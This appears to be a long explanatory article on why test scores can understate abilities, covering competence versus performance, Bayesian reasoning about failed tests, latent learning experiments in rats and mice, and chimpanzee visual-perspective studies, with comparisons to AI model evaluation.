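# Abilities that test scores miss, in animals and AI systems

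## What a test score says about an ability

A test score is a number that summarises how a person, an animal or an artificial intelligence (AI) system performed on a set of tasks under stated conditions. Most people who read a score want to learn about an ability, meaning what the subject can do under some suitable conditions, which may not be those of the test. Two fields of research rely heavily on inferring abilities from scores. In comparative cognition, biologists and psychologists study how animals acquire, store and use information. In AI evaluation, developers and outside researchers test AI systems, now often large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text). A subject can pass a test without the ability the testers had in mind, or fail despite having it, a result known as a false negative.

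### One failed test, several explanations

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes a test of object permanence in dogs, the ability to keep track of things that have gone out of sight. An experimenter puts a reward into a movable container, carries the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. A dog with object permanence should look behind the screen. Dogs do not do this reliably, so early researchers concluded that they lack the ability.

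A dog may fail this test because it lacks object permanence, or because of an auxiliary demand, which is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Here the dog has to ignore the container, and later experiments showed that the container distracts dogs, who track it instead of the reward. Studies with several independent measures now suggest that dogs have object permanence.

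A subject can also fail for reasons other than the test's format. An ability is latent when the subject has it but nothing in the situation prompts the subject to use it. For example, a dog that has just eaten has little reason to search for food. An ability is inhibited when something in the situation or the subject's training suppresses it. A dog taught never to take food without permission might know where the reward is but stay put.

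These explanations overlap. A dog's fear of a strange experimenter can be described as an unmet demand for calm or as an inhibition, and the choice matters little. The explanations are useful in practice because each suggests a different change that should turn failure into success: removing the container, testing before feeding time, or letting the owner give permission. If the dog has no object permanence, none of these changes will help.

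### Competence and performance

The standard terms for this problem, competence and performance, come from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of the language in concrete situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, unaffected by memory limits, distractions, shifts of attention and slips of the tongue. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and linguists have to infer from it the rules that the speaker has mastered.

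The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the distinction with two failures to understand a sentence. An English speaker who gets lost among several nested clauses has run out of working memory, while one who cannot follow Mandarin doesn't know the language. He also gives the example of babies dropping their favourite toys, which may reflect poor motor control rather than ignorance that unsupported objects fall. Psychologists therefore tested infants without requiring them to use their hands. They showed them small puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated without support, and the infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if these violated an expectation.

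In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf define performance and competence without using the word "knowledge", which is awkward to apply to software. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

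Ideal test conditions may include quiet, motivation and a suitable way to respond, but not instruction in the ability being tested. Otherwise, every system that can learn would already count as having every ability it could learn. Firestone discusses a borderline case. Convolutional neural networks, a type of image-recognition program, tended to classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, because they relied on texture rather than shape. Other researchers then trained such networks on images in which texture was no help in identifying the object, and the networks classified by shape. Firestone takes this as a sign that the networks could have used shape all along but had lacked an environment that encouraged it. A more cautious reading is that this type of network can learn to use shape. The networks that failed had been trained on different images, and they may well have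 lacked the ability.

Ability also differs from propensity, which is what a system tends to do. Someone who knows how to swear may go for years without swearing. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) describes abilities as "multi-track dispositions to succeed", which means that an ability shows itself in more than one way and in more than one kind of situation. On this view, a single failure is weak evidence that a system lacks an ability, and a single success may be luck. Measuring propensity requires counting how often the behaviour occurs under ordinary conditions. A test score reflects both ability and propensity. If a language model scores zero on a chemistry test because its developers trained it to refuse such questions, the score is a fair measure of what it tends to do but a very poor measure of what it can do.

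### Errors in both directions

A student who cheats in an exam can pass without competence, and a well-prepared student who panics can fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf use these examples to argue that researchers should be as wary of inferring incompetence from failure as they are of inferring competence from success. Psychologists who study people question both inferences, but according to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study language models question almost exclusively the inference from success. They ask whether a model that passed merely memorised the answers, and much more rarely whether a model that failed had the ability anyway. Millière and Rathkopf regard this asymmetry as a bias, though they suspect it comes from a respectable wish to restrain people who see human qualities in machines on thin evidence. They call the assumption that a failure always indicates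 a missing competence "auxiliary oversight".

One classification divides the factors that can make a competent model fail into three kinds: auxiliary demands in the task, limits on computation, and interference inside the system. Limits on computation can affect an experimental model that refines its internal state in repeated passes. It may choose the wrong word for a gap in a sentence after a few passes and the right one after several dozen, even though the model and the question are the same. Interference appeared when researchers trained small networks on modular addition, in which the total wraps round like the hours on a clock. They found that a network could form a general method for the sums but still do badly on new ones because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its test results recovered only after further training removed the memorised answers. This is an unusually clear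 case of an inhibited ability because the researchers could find the general method inside the network.

The asymmetry may be less marked than Millière and Rathkopf claim. Their claim is a judgement about the literature rather than a count of papers, and several of their own examples come from researchers who did examine failures in this way. Still, others have had a similar impression. Firestone wrote in 2020 that the distinction almost never appeared in scientific comparisons of humans and machines. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that critics were very sceptical about the performance of machines but much less so about the human performance used as the yardstick. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her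 lecture at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, names "performance vs. competence" as one of six principles for evaluating AI. Yet she opens with a list of reasons why scores overestimate what AI models can do, and has no matching list for underestimates.

In Mitchell's own experiments, accuracy alone both overstated and understated AI models' abstract reasoning on one set of puzzles. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. Her group gave the puzzles to people and to three leading AI models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the models received the grids as arrays of numbers and answered correctly, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, against about 90% for people, so accuracy overstated their reasoning.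 Accuracy understated it when the models received the grids as pictures. They did badly, but in some cases they stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it, for instance because they misjudged the dimensions of the grid.

### What a failed test does to the odds

How far a failure should lower one's confidence in an ability is a question of probability, and Bayes' rule answers it. Let A stand for "the subject has the ability" and F for "the subject failed the test". Then:

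P(A | F) = P(F | A) × P(A) / ( P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | not A) × P(not A) )

P(A) is the prior, the probability before the test that a subject has the ability. P(F | A) is the false-negative rate, the share of subjects with the ability who fail. P(F | not A) is the share of subjects without the ability who fail. It is usually below 100%, because some of them pass by luck or by a trick.

Suppose that half of 200 animals have an ability, so the prior is 50%, and that 95% of the animals without it fail a test for it. If the test suits the animals well and only 20% of those with the ability fail, there are 95 + 20 = 115 failures. Only 20 of those 115 animals, or 17%, have the ability, so a failure is strong evidence that an animal lacks it. If the test instead frightens the animals and 80% of those with the ability fail, there are 95 + 80 = 175 failures, and 80 of those animals, or 46%, have the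 ability. A failure on this test barely lowers the probability from the prior of 50%.

| Able subjects who fail | Chance of ability after a failure | Chance of ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 94% |
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 80% | 46% | 80% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

The right-hand column shows why a pass on a badly designed test can still be persuasive. With a false-negative rate of 80%, a pass raises the probability that the ability is present from 50% to 80%, while a failure barely changes it. A sceptic who gives the ability a 10% chance beforehand will end at 2% after a failure on the good test and at 9% after a failure on the frightening one. A low score is therefore informative only when there is reason to think that the false-negative rate is low.

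A different test with different demands is more informative than many repetitions of a poor one. If each failure were independent of the others, ten failures in a row on the frightening test would lower the probability from 50% to 15%. But an animal that fears the apparatus on Monday will probably fear it on Tuesday, and to the extent that one obstacle causes all ten failures, they provide little more information than one.

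The false-negative rate is hard to measure. The direct method is to give the test to subjects already known from other evidence to have the ability. For many abilities the only such subjects are people, and a rate measured on people may not apply to a dog or a language model, because a step that people take without noticing can be a serious obstacle for either.

Test scores can miss abilities in three ways. The test conditions may impose demands that subjects with the ability cannot meet. Averaging over trials, tasks, attempts or individuals may hide a few able individuals or a few successful attempts among many failures. And testers may overlook what subjects do outside tests, where they may use the ability regularly.

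### When a hidden ability is a testable claim

Anyone who believes an animal or model has an ability can always excuse a failed test by blaming some condition, but a claim of hidden ability that survives every possible failure has no content. This danger is familiar in animal research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes how researchers kept the hypothesis that chimpanzees understand what others see by attributing some negative results to poor design or artificial settings. Experimenters have similarly explained failed replications by pointing to differences from the original set-up. Such explanations may well be correct, but after the fact nobody can tell whether to give up the hypothesis or the assumption that the test was fair.

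Research on infants shows how researchers can make progress on this question. Mitchell describes a 2007 experiment in which babies watched a wooden shape with googly eyes try to climb a hill while one puppet helped it up and another pushed it down. Almost all the babies then reached for the helper, and the experimenters concluded that infants prefer those who help. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top, and found that the babies' choices depended on the bouncing. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that small differences in the second group's puppet shows might have kept the babies from seeing what the climber was trying to do. This was a reasonable claim of hidden ability because it specified what might have hidden the ability. In 2024 a third group reported that a replication in 37 laboratories, with many more infants, found no significant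 preference for the helper.

Anyone who claims that a subject has an ability despite failing a test has to say which obstacle caused the failure and remove it. Sometimes the subject still fails. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers do not learn to speak, possibly because of the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers had a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, raised in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, and Firestone concludes that it is now safer to say that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Firestone reaches a similar conclusion about convolutional networks that had to judge whether two shapes were the same. Nine networks scored at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The images were simple and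 the only answers were "same" and "different", so neither poor visual input nor an awkward response format could explain the failure. Firestone grants that a more suitable test might still reverse either conclusion, though fewer alternative explanations remain.

The defenders also need to make their prediction beforehand. Suppose a subject without the ability has a 5% chance of passing any one version of a test. If an experimenter tries twenty versions and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 64%. An experimenter who reports only the version the subject passed will seem to have uncovered a hidden ability. Researchers can guard against this by pre-registering their studies, which means publishing their methods and planned analyses before they collect data. Negative results do sometimes go unpublished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a survey of 210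 researchers in comparative cognition, in which 29 gave negative or uninteresting results as a reason for leaving studies unpublished.

Finally, the changed test needs a control that lacks the ability, because an easier test may also be easier to pass without it. Clever Hans, a horse with a reputation for arithmetic, turned out to be reading his questioners' faces. In the test with the hidden reward, the control could be a dog that did not see where the experimenter went. If that dog also walks straight to the treat once the container is gone, the new version measures smell. For a language model, the control might be a similar model whose training left out the relevant material. If both models pass after the same extra instruction, the instruction probably taught them the answer.

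## Mice that knew a task before their scores showed it

Researchers who study learning usually train an animal on a task, plot its daily score, and treat the curve as a record of what the animal knows. Experiments on rats around 1930 showed that the curve can lag far behind the learning. More recent experiments on mice suggest that a reward, which an animal needs to learn many tasks, can also keep its score low while it learns.

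### Rats that learned a maze without food

The psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the best-known of the early experiments in 1930. Once a day they put hungry rats into a maze of 14 T-shaped units, each with one arm that led onwards and one dead end, and counted the wrong turns. One group always found food at the end, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food there and kept making many errors. A third group found no food for the first ten days, then found it on the eleventh.

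The third group first found food after running the maze on day 11, so it could not affect their runs until day 12. They did as well that day as the rats that had eaten after every run, according to a textbook figure based on the data, Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout while wandering but had no reason to use it until they found food. Psychologists call this latent learning. Hugh Blodgett had reported the same pattern in 1929, using a shorter, six-unit maze and withholding food from two groups for different numbers of days.

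A single meal is unlikely to have taught the third group the maze. By their second run, the rats in the first group had also eaten once at the end of the maze, and they still made many errors. They had the meal without the ten days of exploration, so they serve as a control that lacked the ability. The unfed rats did improve slightly before any food appeared, so a little of their learning was visible all along.

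### Mice without the water tube

In *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019) found that mice did better when the reward was taken away. The researchers trained 14 thirsty mice to tell two tones apart. Each mouse sat with its head held still in front of a water tube. A lick after one tone, the target, counted as a hit, and the mouse received a drop of water. A lick after the other tone, the foil, counted as a false alarm, and the mouse received nothing and had to wait 7 to 9 seconds for the next trial instead of 2 to 3.

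The mice did about 400 trials a day with water available. Partway through, a motor pulled the tube out of sight and out of reach of the whiskers for 20 to 40 trials, called probe trials. The tones continued and the experimenters kept recording licks, but licking no longer had any consequences.

Between trials 1,500 and 2,000, when water was available, the mice licked after 95.8% of targets and 81.6% of foils. If both tones are equally frequent, that is about 57% correct, slightly better than the 50% they would get by licking every time. On probe trials during the same period, they licked after 92.8% of targets and 18.7% of foils, or about 87% correct.

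One might suspect that the mice had simply learned more by the time the probe trials came round. A comparison with the blocks immediately before and after rules this out, because the false alarms came back with the tube:

| | Before (water) | Probe (no tube) | After (water) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 91.3% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| False alarms | 81.9% | 15.5% | 77.7% |
| Correct, if both tones are equally frequent | 55% | 87% | 56% |
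| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.40 | 2.46 | 0.53 |

The last row needs some explanation. Percent correct depends both on how well a subject tells the tones apart and on how ready it is to respond. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. It assumes that each tone produces an internal signal that varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and that the subject responds whenever the signal exceeds a threshold. The position of the threshold is the subject's response bias. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

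d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A mouse that licks equally often after both tones has a d′ of zero, however often it licks. From the average rates in the table, d′ is 1.36 − 0.91 = 0.45 before the probe trials and 1.23 − (−1.02) = 2.25 during them. The published values differ slightly because Kuchibhotla and colleagues calculated d′ for each mouse and then averaged the results.

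Mice that had only just started training could hardly tell the tones apart, with or without the water tube. In the first 500 trials, they licked after 82% of targets and 78% of foils with the tube in place. Without it they licked much less, after 36% of targets and 25% of foils. This is good evidence that the probe trials were not just an easier test that an untrained mouse could pass.

Kuchibhotla and colleagues followed seven of the mice through all of their training. They called a mouse an expert when its d′ stayed above 2, with false alarms below 50%, for at least 100 trials. On average, the mice reached this level after 4,728 trials with water available, but they had already reached it in the probe trials after 1,765. At 400 trials a day, the difference is about a week.

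### Other tasks and other animals

The tube itself may have tempted thirsty mice to lick. To test this, the experimenters trained other mice to press a lever, and the tube appeared only briefly to deliver water that a mouse had earned. Until then, trials with and without rewards looked identical. When rewards were available, these mice pressed after 95.3% of targets and 80.0% of foils. Without rewards, they pressed after 86.5% of targets and 37.5% of foils. This improvement was clear, though smaller than with licking.

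Six freely moving rats learned a different rule, in which a tone alone meant that food was coming and a light followed by the tone meant that it was not. Early in training, during sessions with food, the rats spent 61% of the five seconds after the tone alone at the food cup, and 50% after the light and tone. In tests without food, the figures were 70% and 31%. Two ferrets that learned to distinguish trains of clicks also did better without reward.

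Kuchibhotla and colleagues also reanalysed an older experiment in which a tone warned eight rats of an electric shock unless a light came first. The rats stopped pressing a lever for sugar when they expected a shock. In a test without shocks, they responded to the warning as before but pressed more when the light had come before the tone. The rats had finished their training before this test, so the experiment shows that the effect extends to punishment but provides little evidence of how early they had learned the rule.

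The animals also differed less from one another when no reward was available. With water, the seven mice needed from 2,187 to 8,838 trials to become experts. In the probe trials, the range was 1,348 to 2,332. Some narrowing is expected when every mouse finishes sooner, but the standard deviation also fell from 43% of the average to 20%. The six rats took three to eight days with food and two or three days without.

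Kuchibhotla and colleagues' data do not fully support their conclusion that the context of testing, rather than "smartness", was the main source of the differences between animals. They fitted a model of learning to each animal and tested how much of the spread between animals each part of the model could produce by itself. For the mice, the effect of reward on responding could account for 99.7% and the speed of learning for 74.8%. Because these figures overlap, they are not separate shares of the spread, and the speed of learning may still have contributed a lot. The sample of seven mice was also small.

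The same model gives a possible explanation of the false alarms. In simplified form, the chance that a mouse licks after a tone is:

P(lick) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(E − c × I) / σ))

E is the learned drive to lick after that tone, I is the learned drive to hold back, and σ is the amount of randomness in the choice. The number c sets how strongly restraint affects the choice, and it is 1 on probe trials and smaller when water is available. If E is 3 for both tones, I is 0.5 for the target and 5 for the foil, and σ and c are both 1, the mouse licks after 92% of targets and 12% of foils. If c falls to 0.5, the figures become 94% and 62%. The mouse has learned the same thing in both cases, but its restraint has less influence when water is available.

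Mice may have sensible reasons to lick at everything. Kuchibhotla and colleagues calculated that early in training, indiscriminate licking brought in the most water per minute. Licking is also the only way a mouse can find out whether the rule has changed. The ordinary score accurately recorded the animals' propensity but was a poor measure of their ability.

### A weaker urge to respond

Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues (2022), in *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, ran a similar experiment with people and came to a different conclusion. Sixty participants saw twelve unfamiliar figures, one at a time, and had to learn by trial and error which six they should press a button for. A correct press earned two cents and a wrong one lost two cents. Not pressing earned or lost nothing and gave no feedback. Five times during the 588 trials, the researchers stopped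 the feedback for 36 trials, and participants were told to carry on as before.

The basic finding also held in people, whose d′ rose by 0.47 on average without feedback. However, their hit rate fell by 8 percentage points and their false alarm rate by 15, whereas the hit rate of the mice had hardly changed. Some of the rise in d′ could come from ordinary learning, because Kurtenbach and colleagues compared each block without feedback to an earlier block. When the feedback returned, d′ fell by only 0.15, and the fall was evident in only one of the two groups of 30 people.

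To get round this problem, Kurtenbach and colleagues modelled each choice separately:

P(press) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q + b) / τ))

Q is the learned value of a figure, which moves towards 1 if pressing earns money and towards −1 if pressing loses money. The bias b is the urge to press regardless of the figure. The temperature τ determines how random the choices are. If feedback had been hiding what people knew, their choices should have followed the learned values more closely once feedback stopped, and τ should have fallen. If feedback only made people keener to press, b should have fallen instead.

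The model in which only b changed fitted best. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, its median score was 557.9, compared with 561.6 for a model in which nothing changed and 566.9 for one in which only τ changed. When Kurtenbach and colleagues let both change, b was clearly lower without feedback and τ was about the same. They concluded that people had become more cautious and had not revealed any hidden knowledge.

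Caution alone could raise d′ here, although d′ is designed to be independent of response bias and in the standard theory caution would not affect it. The formula above describes an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends, which differs slightly in shape from the curve that d′ assumes. Most participants began with a tendency to press for everything. For figures that earned money, the pressing rate soon reached the flat top of the curve, where a weaker urge to press made little difference. For figures that lost money, the rate had to fall through the steep part, where the same change in urge prevented many presses.

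Someone who presses for 95% of the right figures and 80% of the wrong ones has odds of pressing of 19 to 1 and 4 to 1. In the model, a weaker general urge to press divides both odds by the same number. If that number is 3, the hit rate falls to 86% and the false-alarm rate to 57%. Accuracy rises from 57.5% to about 65% and d′ from 0.80 to 0.92, although the person knows no more about the figures than before.

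Kuchibhotla and colleagues had argued against an explanation of this kind. They reasoned that if the tube merely added to the urge to lick, removing it should reduce hits and false alarms equally, but it did not. Kurtenbach's curve shows that a uniform change in urge can have unequal effects, so this argument fails. Kuchibhotla and colleagues also made a second argument that does not depend on the first. They fitted a model in which only the threshold for licking moved, and it could not reproduce the animals' progress both with and without reward.

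The sizes of the changes can also be used to test whether a general loss of urge explains the results. When the tube was removed, the mice's false alarm rate fell from 81.9% to 15.5%, a roughly 25-fold drop in the odds. A general loss of urge should have reduced the odds of a hit by the same factor, lowering the hit rate from 91.3% to about 30%, but the hit rate was 89.1%. Using the slightly different averages given earlier, with hits at 95.8%, the predicted rate is about 54%, still far below the 92.8% that Kuchibhotla and colleagues observed. The evidence from the lever-pressing mice is less clear, because the same calculation predicts a hit rate of 75% and the actual rate was 86.5%.

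These calculations use group averages, and they may underestimate the urge to lick when hit rates are close to 100%. A mouse may miss 4% of targets because its attention wanders, not because its urge to lick is weak. Its urge to lick after a target could then be far stronger than a hit rate of 96% suggests, and it could keep licking after targets even if that urge fell a lot. The bias explanation would then still be possible, but only if the mouse's urge to lick already differed greatly between the two tones while it was licking at both.

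The two explanations are therefore less opposed than they seem. An animal that has not learned which tone brings water will lick equally often after both, however weak its urge to lick. The mice did this in their first 500 trials. A mouse that licks after 89% of targets and 15.5% of foils must have learned the difference. If an urge to lick hid this learning when water was available, then the urge was what inhibited the ability. Kurtenbach and colleagues did show, however, that a rise in d′ alone does not establish hidden knowledge. In their experiment, hits fell along with false alarms and d′ rose only slightly, so the case for hidden knowledge in people is weak.

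If the bias explanation is right, according to Kurtenbach and colleagues, removing feedback should not help when people get the same information whether or not they respond, and it should make performance worse when the task favours holding back. The rats waiting for food come fairly close to the first case, since the food arrived whatever they did, though they may have had to visit the cup to find out whether it had come. They still did better without food, and they spent no less time at the cup after the rewarded signal.

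Probe trials also have limits. The mice soon noticed that a missing tube meant no water, and they began to stop licking after 60 to 150 probe trials in total. Kuchibhotla and colleagues therefore excluded from the learning curves all probe trials after a mouse's hit rate had peaked, which probably made the curves look somewhat cleaner. In a later review, *Slow or sudden*, Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) acknowledge that probe trials still depend on a response that the animal learned with rewards. They also mention that in ordinary trials, mice begin to wait longer to lick after the foil than after the target, long before they stop licking after the foil. This sign of learning can be seen without removing the tube, but a score that only records whether a mouse licked misses it.

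### Ten rewards in a labyrinth

Even judged by probe trials, the mice needed well over a thousand trials to learn which of two tones meant water. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed much faster learning when they left mice alone overnight. A tunnel led from the home cage into a dark maze that forked six times on the way to each of its 64 dead ends. A port at one dead end gave a drop of water when a mouse poked it, then nothing for 90 seconds. Ten of the mice were thirsty. The other ten had water in their cages and received none in the maze. One of these hardly entered the maze, which left 19 mice for the analysis.

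All ten thirsty mice found the water port within 2,000 seconds. Their first journeys to it from the entrance could take hundreds of moves between junctions. After about ten rewards they became efficient, and late in the night about three-quarters of their journeys followed the shortest route. That route requires six correct decisions in a row. At each junction a mouse can take either of two branches or turn back, so a mouse choosing at random would get all six right about once in 729 attempts.

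A mouse could have followed its own scent to the water. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore rotated the maze by 180 degrees for four experienced mice, so that any marks on the floor or walls would lead to the wrong place. Three of the mice went to the water before visiting that place, and the fourth made one wrong visit first. Scent may still have helped the mice earlier, since the experimenters rotated the maze only after several hours.

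A choice among three equally likely options carries log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits, so the six decisions carry about 9.5 bits, which Rosenberg and colleagues round to "10-bit choices". They compare this with a common laboratory task in which a mouse turns a small wheel left or right depending on where a light appears. That task involves one bit, and a mouse may need 5,000 rewards to learn it. Some errors in the wheel task could be deliberate exploration, since mice in the labyrinth went off to explore after about 90% of their drinks, and a mouse with only two possible answers can explore only by giving the wrong one.

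The mice in the labyrinth clearly learned from more than rewards. On their first deep trip into the maze, most went to a dead end and then returned to the exit without a wrong turn, though they had never practised the way home. They usually took a different route from the one they had taken in. At least five of the ten thirsty mice later suddenly became able to reach the water directly from distant parts of the maze. An average over all ten would have made this change look gradual. Rosenberg and colleagues thought the mice without a water reward might also have learned the layout, as Tolman's rats did, but did not test this by giving those mice a reason to use it.

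*Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, a preprint from the same laboratory (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026), addresses this question with a maze that the experimenters can rearrange. Mice new to the maze solved a complex route within a few rewards and could apply what they had learned to similar routes. Computer modelling suggests that much of the learning happened before the first reward. This would be latent learning in Tolman's sense, but a model that fits the animals' behaviour is weaker evidence than a control group that received the reward without exploring first.

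*Mice in the Manhattan Maze*, an earlier conference paper by Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2024), describes mice that ran back and forth between two water ports in a maze of this kind. The mice learned a route with nine turns in about ten round trips. Their first return journey was only about half as long as their first journey out, although they had never travelled in that direction before. On the second day they learned new routes in about three round trips.

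Both papers also describe mutant mice born without a hippocampus and without most or all of the neocortex, brain regions that many researchers consider essential for this kind of learning. In the earlier experiments these mice took two to three times as long to solve the maze, which could easily be mistaken for poor learning. The preprint attributes most of the delay to inefficient exploration. Once the mutants had found the water, they could learn routes, apply them to new problems and remember them for weeks.

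Forced-choice tasks, which allow an animal only a fixed set of responses, seem to hide at most part of the ability that mice show in the labyrinth. In the two-tone experiment, removing the tube reduced the training needed for an expert score by a factor of 2.7. If half the tones were targets, a mouse would still have received about 800 drops of water in 1,765 trials, compared with about ten in the labyrinth. The two experiments used different standards of success, but that hardly accounts for an 80-fold difference.

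Much of the remaining difference probably reflects a different ability. Mice live in tunnels, and in the wild they have to find their way to water and back. The link between a tone's pitch and a lick is arbitrary, and counting bits does not put the two kinds of learning on the same scale. Kuchibhotla and colleagues kept the tones and the response the same and changed only whether a reward was available, so their experiment can show that a mouse had already learned a rule its score did not reflect. The labyrinth changes the problem itself, along with the mouse's freedom to move, set its own pace and explore.

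Caltech's *Mice can learn much faster than previously thought* reports that students exploring a video-game copy of the labyrinth needed about as many successes as the mice. This presumably doesn't mean that students and mice would learn the meaning of two tones equally quickly. A fairer test would play the tones in the maze, with one indicating a left turn and the other a right turn. If freely moving mice learned that rule after ten or twenty rewards, the standard apparatus would seem to be the cause of the slow learning observed in it. If they still needed hundreds, the labyrinth would have revealed an ability to learn routes that forced-choice tasks don't measure.

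## Apes and children tested under unequal conditions

The experiments on mice compared animals of one species. Comparisons between species are harder to interpret because apes and children often take nominally the same test under different conditions, so the conditions may explain a gap between their scores. The test can matter just as much within one species. In tests where chimpanzees had to beg from people, they seemed not to know what others can see, but they seemed to know it when they competed with each other.

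### Begging for food

*What Young Chimpanzees Know about Seeing* (Povinelli and Eddy, 1996) reports 15 studies of chimpanzees and preschool children. Each study included six or seven young chimpanzees, all born within eight months of one another. In some studies, a chimpanzee could beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see the chimpanzee.

The chimpanzees chose correctly when one person faced them and the other had turned her back. They begged from either person when one had a bucket over his head (described in Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001), and they also begged from a person wearing a blindfold (mentioned in Kaminski, Call and Tomasello, 2008). Yet the same animals readily followed people's gaze and quickly learned rules about faces and eyes. Povinelli and Eddy concluded there was little evidence that young chimpanzees understand seeing as a mental event.

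Povinelli and Eddy suggested that chimpanzees might come to understand seeing when older, might judge attention by something other than the eyes, or might never understand seeing as humans do. All three suggestions explain the failure by something about the chimpanzees rather than the test. Povinelli and Eddy had some reason to trust the test, since they had used it to check predictions about how children of different ages would perform, but it may still not have suited chimpanzees.

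Hare and colleagues thought the begging test was unnatural because it requires a chimpanzee to expect help from someone who could keep the food. Chimpanzees almost always compete for food that one animal can monopolise. Choosing between two people is also complicated, and the chimpanzees needed hundreds of training trials before they could take part meaningfully.

### Competing for food

In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) replaced the helpful human with a rival chimpanzee. A subordinate and a dominant animal waited on opposite sides of a room about 3 by 3 metres. Both could look in under their partly raised doors. In the most important version, one piece of food lay in the open and another behind a small barrier, where only the subordinate could see it.

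Dominant chimpanzees took nearly all the food that they could see and easily reach, so a subordinate that knew what its rival could see would be expected to go for the piece hidden from that rival. The subordinate got a short head start and had to choose before it saw where the dominant was going. Ten chimpanzees were tested in 27 pairs, and nine of them served as subordinates.

The subordinates took significantly more hidden than visible food. *Chimpanzee social cognition* (Call, 2001) gives a probability below 1% that a difference this large would arise by chance if the animals had no preference. The subordinates showed no significant preference when the barrier was transparent, which suggests that they were not simply attracted to food near a barrier. However, the two tests involved only eight and ten animals, and a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other do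 not by themselves prove that the animals treated the barriers differently.

In the 2001 experiments, Hare and colleagues varied what the dominant chimpanzee had seen earlier. Nine subordinates competed in 33 pairs, and the food was always behind one of two opaque barriers. The subordinates got more food when the dominant had not seen the experimenters hide it, or had seen them hide it but not move it afterwards. The room looked the same in every condition by the time the subordinates chose. The subordinates also got more food when the experimenters replaced a dominant that had seen the hiding with one that had not.

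In a further experiment, the experimenters hid two pieces of food, and the dominant chimpanzee saw them hide only one. The subordinates did not choose consistently. Hare and colleagues attributed this to a change in the competition, which may be right, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result.

### A failed replication

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, tried to repeat the competition in eight experiments with seven chimpanzees that Povinelli had studied since they were infants. The chimpanzees were now 11 to 13 years old, so it was harder to argue that they were too young to understand seeing.

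Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli distinguished between the food a subordinate ended up with and the food it tried to take first. A subordinate may end up with the hidden piece because the dominant has taken the visible one. Only a choice made before the dominant enters can show that the subordinate took its rival's view into account. In the original experiments, two observers agreed after each trial which piece the subordinate was approaching, but there was no video for anyone else to check. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli instead recorded which piece the subordinate reached for, and a second observer checked the recordings.

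Their subordinates also tended to end up with the hidden food, but they did not reach for it first. The table gives the number of pairs in which the subordinate reached first for one piece more often than for the other:

| Version of the test | Hidden food | Visible food | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers like those in the original | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Larger barriers, with an extra empty one | 6 | 3 | 10 |
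| Subordinate reaches through a hole in its door | 6 | 5 | 8 |

Across the three versions, 16 cases favoured the hidden food and 16 favoured the visible food. The last version was meant to make the subordinates less afraid, and they did reach for food on 97% of trials, but they still showed no preference.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also tested whether subordinate chimpanzees might prefer food near a barrier out of habit, rather than because they know what a dominant can see. Subordinates often feed along walls and other structures while dominants take the food in the open. The experimenters sometimes turned the barrier sideways so that it hid nothing. In 10 pairs the subordinate preferred the food beside the sideways barrier, and in 4 it preferred the food in the open. When the barrier did hide the food, the subordinate preferred the hidden food in 9 pairs and the food in the open in 5.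 But the preference for food beside the sideways barrier was only marginally significant, and it did not recur when the experimenters repeated the test. They concluded that neither habit nor knowledge of what the dominant could see accounted for the animals' choices.

The measurement was more careful than in the original, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest preference for hidden food because it was small. Only six chimpanzees served as subordinates, and each pair had four trials in each version.

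### Room to compete

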